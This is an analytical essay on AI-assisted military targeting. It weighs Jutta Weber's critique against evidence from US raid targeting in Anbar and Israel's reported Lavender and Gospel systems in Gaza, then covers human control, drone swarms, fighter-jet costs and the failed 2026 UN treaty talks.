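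The network diagrams were also messy. One analyst entered farm animals as persons to track the sheep a shepherd was using to smuggle weapons. Others showed how strong a relationship was by the distance between two icons, which algorithms could not read. Staff called the tangled charts "hair balls". A line labelled "associated" could make a delivery boy look like an insurgent, and a diagram full of such lines helped persuade headquarters that a man was important enough to raid.

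Lindsay confirms Weber's point about guilt by association but gives a different cause. The SEALs preferred raids to negotiating with tribal leaders or supporting development, and the intelligence staff, who had lower status, felt pressure to supply them with targets. The staff generally started with someone an informant, another unit or an Iraqi militia already considered a "bad guy", and built the network around him. Headquarters kept a top-ten list with equal shares for its three subordinate units to avoid appearing to have favourites.

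The friction made this worse, because the data systems were easiest to repair where they served the familiar process of preparing a raid. The unit also had few ways to learn from its mistakes. The spreadsheet that tracked its missions had no field for the target's name and held little data about results. Lindsay could not measure how the raids affected the insurgency, or how many of the people captured were innocent.

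His account also has limits. He was the officer responsible for tribal engagement, and the colleagues he was describing had often rejected his advice. His unit used drones only for surveillance and had far fewer resources than the secret commands it imitated. It also operated before the disposition matrix existed, and a better-equipped agency may have come much closer to the searchable database Weber describes.

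Even so, Lindsay's evidence shows that an organisation can steadily produce doubtful targets with spreadsheets, slides and very little data mining. Better software would probably have given this unit more leads, but software did not create its demand for raids. It matters which is the main cause, because limits on databases would do little to restrain commanders who can fill a target list by hand.

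The Combating Terrorism Center's *Data, AI, and the Future of U.S. Counterterrorism* takes the opposite view to Weber's and recommends that the United States make more use of its terrorism data and automate basic analytical tasks. It also calls for better data about counterterrorism itself. Lindsay's unit badly needed such data because it could not easily check how often it had captured the people it set out to find. But the same investment could also speed up the production of targets, and in Anbar the staff focused on the next raid and left earlier results largely unexamined.

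## Does the argument fit AI targeting in Gaza, and would human control help?

Weber had a feeling of déjà vu when she read the journalist Yuval Abraham's reports on how Israel chose its targets in Gaza. Her December 2024 article in the German journal *PROKLA* compares the American disposition matrix with two Israeli systems. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and the Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew) marks buildings that the army says militants use. Weber thinks Israeli analysts, like American ones, search large stores of data for features they consider typical of terrorists, but she writes only that the two approaches "seem" to have parallels.

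### What officers reported and what the army denies

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All had served in the war that followed October 7, 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. According to the officers, Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another militant group. A military data science team trained the software on data about known operatives so that it could find people with similar features. Officers decide how high a rating makes someone a potential target.

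Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that the software was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man. Other software alerted officers when a targeted man came home, and the air force bombed the house.

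The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It says it has no artificial intelligence that identifies or predicts who is a terrorist, and that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to verify every target independently. However, *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

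The accounts may conflict partly because the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. But the two sides also disagree about what the software does, and on this there is evidence from an officer whose post is known, as well as from anonymous officers. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI centre of the intelligence unit 8200. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. He also insisted that people make the final decision. The lecture is good evidence that the army had such software, but not of how officers used it after October 7.

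Another reason Weber doubts the denial is the announced cooperation between the IDF and Palantir. This is weaker evidence, because a deal with an American supplier does not show how a particular Israeli database works. She also suggests that analysts drew on social media, but marks this as a presumption. The +972 report mentions social media connections only when quoting a 2021 book in which Unit 8200's commander explained how to build a "target machine", and the book does not name Lavender. Weber's guess is plausible, but the officers did not confirm it.

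Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In its news release *Gaza*, the organisation wrote that Lavender and the Gospel both use machine learning, but that it could not document when, where or how extensively the military was using the tools. An analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI at first expected the Gospel to play a limited role, but became more concerned after the reports on Lavender. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

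### How many targets the Gospel produced

The Gospel's output is better documented, but Weber gets the number wrong. She writes that it produced 50 targets on some days, as many as human analysts used to find in a year. The comparison comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* in November 2023. Kochavi said that during the 2021 operation in Gaza the army's AI-based "machine" generated 100 new targets a day, up from 50 a year in the past. Weber's error weakens her own case, because it implies a rate 365 times the old one instead of 730 times.

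OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) gives another baseline. Tal Mimran, a lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, estimated that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. He also said the Gospel passes its recommendations to a human analyst.

The number of strikes rose too. The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. In 2021 it had attacked 1,500 in 11 days, about 136 a day, and intelligence officers told +972 that the air force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, had then run out of targets of military value. These figures don't measure the quality of the targets. One member of the army's targeting division said that staff felt judged by how many targets they generated.

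### What an error rate of 10 per cent means

The 10 per cent error rate is the share of marked people whom the hand check found to be wrongly marked. Applied to the 37,000 people Lavender marked, it gives 3,700 people wrongly marked. The rate cannot refer to Gaza's whole population of roughly two million, because 10 per cent of that would be 200,000 people, more than five times as many as Lavender marked.

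The figure of 3,700 is also not a count of people killed, since the army did not bomb everyone on the list. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the officers' report that the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war.

The figure of 3,700 could also be too low. The staff drew their sample at one time, while the total of 37,000 was a peak that depended on the threshold officers set. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 were correctly identified, Lavender would have found 33,300 operatives, more than the roughly 30,000 members Israel estimated Hamas had in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's members could make up the difference, but only if the software had missed almost nobody. Otherwise, Israel's estimate was too low, the error rate at the peak was above 10 per cent, or the label "operative" covered many people who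 were not fighters.

Testimony from a source who had worked with the data science team supports the last explanation. The source said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they could have counted a rescue worker as a correct result. The IDF's own summary of the law limits lawful human targets to members of an organised armed group and people taking a direct part in hostilities, which is a much narrower category than people affiliated with Hamas.

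### Is error built into the system?

Weber argues that such errors result from systematized tinkering and are not just early problems that will be fixed. She is right that no rating can completely separate militants from other people. A police officer and a militant may phone the same people, and in a war both may keep changing their address. But military officers choose the threshold, and a stricter one wrongly marks fewer people but misses more militants.

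Suppose, for illustration, that software with a strict threshold marks 15,000 people, 450 of them (3 per cent) by mistake. Officers then loosen the threshold until the software marks 37,000 people, 10 per cent of them by mistake. Of the 22,000 people added, 3,250, or about 15 per cent, are mistakes. The average error rate for the whole list therefore understates the risk to the people added last.

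B. said that on days without enough highly rated targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors kept demanding more. When the definition of a Hamas operative was broader, he said, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

Weber's article contains a reply to the argument about thresholds. Officers can apply a strict threshold only to a defined category, and there is no agreed definition of a terrorist. She also cites the military's demand for "enough" targets. She writes that even a simple database without data mining would produce a steep rise in suspects if its categories were vague. This is a good reply, but it shifts her argument, because the algorithm is not the main cause if vague categories and impatient commanders can produce the same result without one.

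The most common mistakes were also more mundane than Weber's theory suggests. B. attributed most of them to phones that a target had given to his son, his brother or a stranger. Sources also mentioned residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative. A careful analyst could catch many such errors without changing how the software learns. Weber's account better fits other cases, such as the relatives and civil defence workers whom Lavender marked because their communication patterns resembled those of militants.

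### How much was policy?

According to the officers, the army widened its targeting policy before it had a list of people to target. It had previously bombed private homes to kill an individual only when the target was a senior commander. After October 7 it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. But Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used Lavender to find them. The sequence was similar in Anbar, where the demand for raids came before the data that justified them.

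Policy also had a larger effect than misidentification on how many civilians could die. Two officers said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. In ten strikes, an error rate of 10 per cent would mean one wrongly identified man, while the limits would allow 150 to 200 civilian deaths. That range is a maximum, not a count of actual deaths, and the IDF says it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. Suchman, writing about the Gospel, also points to looser limits on civilian deaths and broader permission to bomb non-military targets.

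The software increased the scale of targeting. An officer who had to build a case against each man could never have worked through tens of thousands of names in a few weeks, so the slowness of the old procedure limited the killing. Weber is right that producing targets faster speeds up destruction. Gaza gives less support to her stronger claim, that the logic of these systems explains why so many innocent people die, because even a Lavender that never made a mistake would have directed bombs at family homes.

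B. also defended Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point, because grieving people make mistakes too. The reports give no error rate for lists that officers compiled by hand, so they don't show whether Lavender made worse choices than people would have. They do suggest that it let officers choose targets far more often.

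### What human control would require

Weber's view of control starts from the meaning of autonomy. In the Kantian tradition, an autonomous person is self-aware and acts on their own decisions. Engineers use the word for something much simpler, such as a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship. In *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (2023), Weber argues that autonomous weapons are autonomous only in the engineers' sense. They may behave unpredictably, but they have no intentions, and programmers supply their categories and norms. She and Lucy Suchman treat autonomy as a property of people and machines acting together in *Human-Machine Autonomies* (2016).

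From this point of view, showing that a human took part is not enough. B. took part but said he had "zero added value as a human". He could authorise a strike, but he had neither the time nor the evidence to form an opinion about it. The people who selected the training data, accepted a 10 per cent error rate or moved the threshold had more control than he did, although none of them approved a particular bombing. Weber suggests that officers deferred to the software because people tend to credit machines with high authority and because the military was pressing the officers for targets.

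The reporting on Lavender suggests that identifiable people made each of those decisions, and that an investigator with access could find out who they were. This is evidence against a worry a lawyer might raise, that nobody is responsible when control is spread across so many people and machines.

Paderborn University lists two 2024 articles by Weber and her colleague Jens Hälterlein on the limits of ethical AI principles in war. Lavender illustrates the problem well, because an army could claim to have met a principle of testing by checking a few hundred names, and a principle of human oversight by having someone listen for a male voice. In *PROKLA*, Weber makes the related complaint that armed forces now present AI as an ethical instrument. The IDF says its targets undergo legal checks, but she suspects that military lawyers often have very little time for each one.

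Regulation could give officers more time to review each name. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours. A two-hour review of every name would take 74,000 hours, or about three months for 100 officers working eight hours a day. Kochavi said the targeting division had hundreds of members, so a proper review was feasible, but not at the speed the army wanted. Rules could also forbid fixed allowances for civilian deaths and require armies to measure errors at every threshold they use.

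A requirement for human control is difficult to enforce. The IDF's directives already require an independent examination of each target, and if the officers are telling the truth, the army ignored that requirement when it became inconvenient. Outside inspection would therefore matter more than another principle. Weber supports calls to outlaw systems like Lavender, but leaves open whether and how meaningful human control can work. Her research network on the subject is funded from 2022 to 2026, with Hälterlein as scientific coordinator.

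### Drone swarms and future aircraft

Weber's 2023 article is mainly about *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher Stuart Russell released in 2017. In the film, swarms of small drones use face recognition to kill politicians and students, some of whom the attackers have selected through social media. Weber prefers it to the *Terminator* films because its drones have no consciousness and apply criteria someone has given them. She wants a ban on such weapons.

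Weber's praise for *Slaughterbots* is hard to reconcile with her criticism of FESTOS, the project that imagined a swarm of artificial insects, because the film also tells a frightening story about something that could happen. Unlike FESTOS, the film was made to prevent a weapon, and Russell says it combines existing technologies. But Weber does not consider whether a film seen by millions might also make armies want the drones.

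Weber writes that autonomous drones are already in operation, citing a Ukrainian company's announcement and an unconfirmed UN report from Libya. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, describe weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility. Both can be true, because a drone may find and attack a target without further human input even though people decided where to send it and what it should look for.

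Weber's chapter in their book covers the climate and material costs of the Future Combat Air System, which Germany, France and Spain are developing as a network of fighter jets, drones and a shared data cloud. She cites estimates that building an American F-35 fighter takes 417 kilograms of rare earths and that the jet burns 5,600 litres of fuel per flight hour, 60 per cent more than the older F-16. China processes at least 85 per cent of the world's rare earth ore. No one has estimated the new system's total emissions, which she considers a political omission.

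She doubts that the system will ever be finished, because of its emissions and its dependence on scarce materials. But she also argues that arms manufacturers can outbid civilian buyers for those materials. If so, a shortage would disrupt the production of wind turbines and electric cars before it stopped the production of a fighter jet. Her evidence is stronger on the burden the aircraft would place on other people than on whether the project will fail.

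### The UN talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states supporting a legally binding instrument. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted governments to negotiate one within a year.

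But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, delegates failed to agree on treaty negotiations on November 21 after an all-night session. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American as well as Russian opposition. The delegates settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not contain any legal obligations. Ziegler, a law professor, also reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that they could not agree to negotiate a binding ban.

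Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to Lavender. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Lavender proposes a name, an officer approves it and a pilot drops the bomb. Weber complains that years of argument about autonomous weapons drew attention away from such targeting software. Fortune (2024) similarly noted that much press coverage had focused on "Terminator-style" machines. To cover Lavender, a treaty would have to regulate how armies compile target lists, including what evidence an officer must examine before approving a name.
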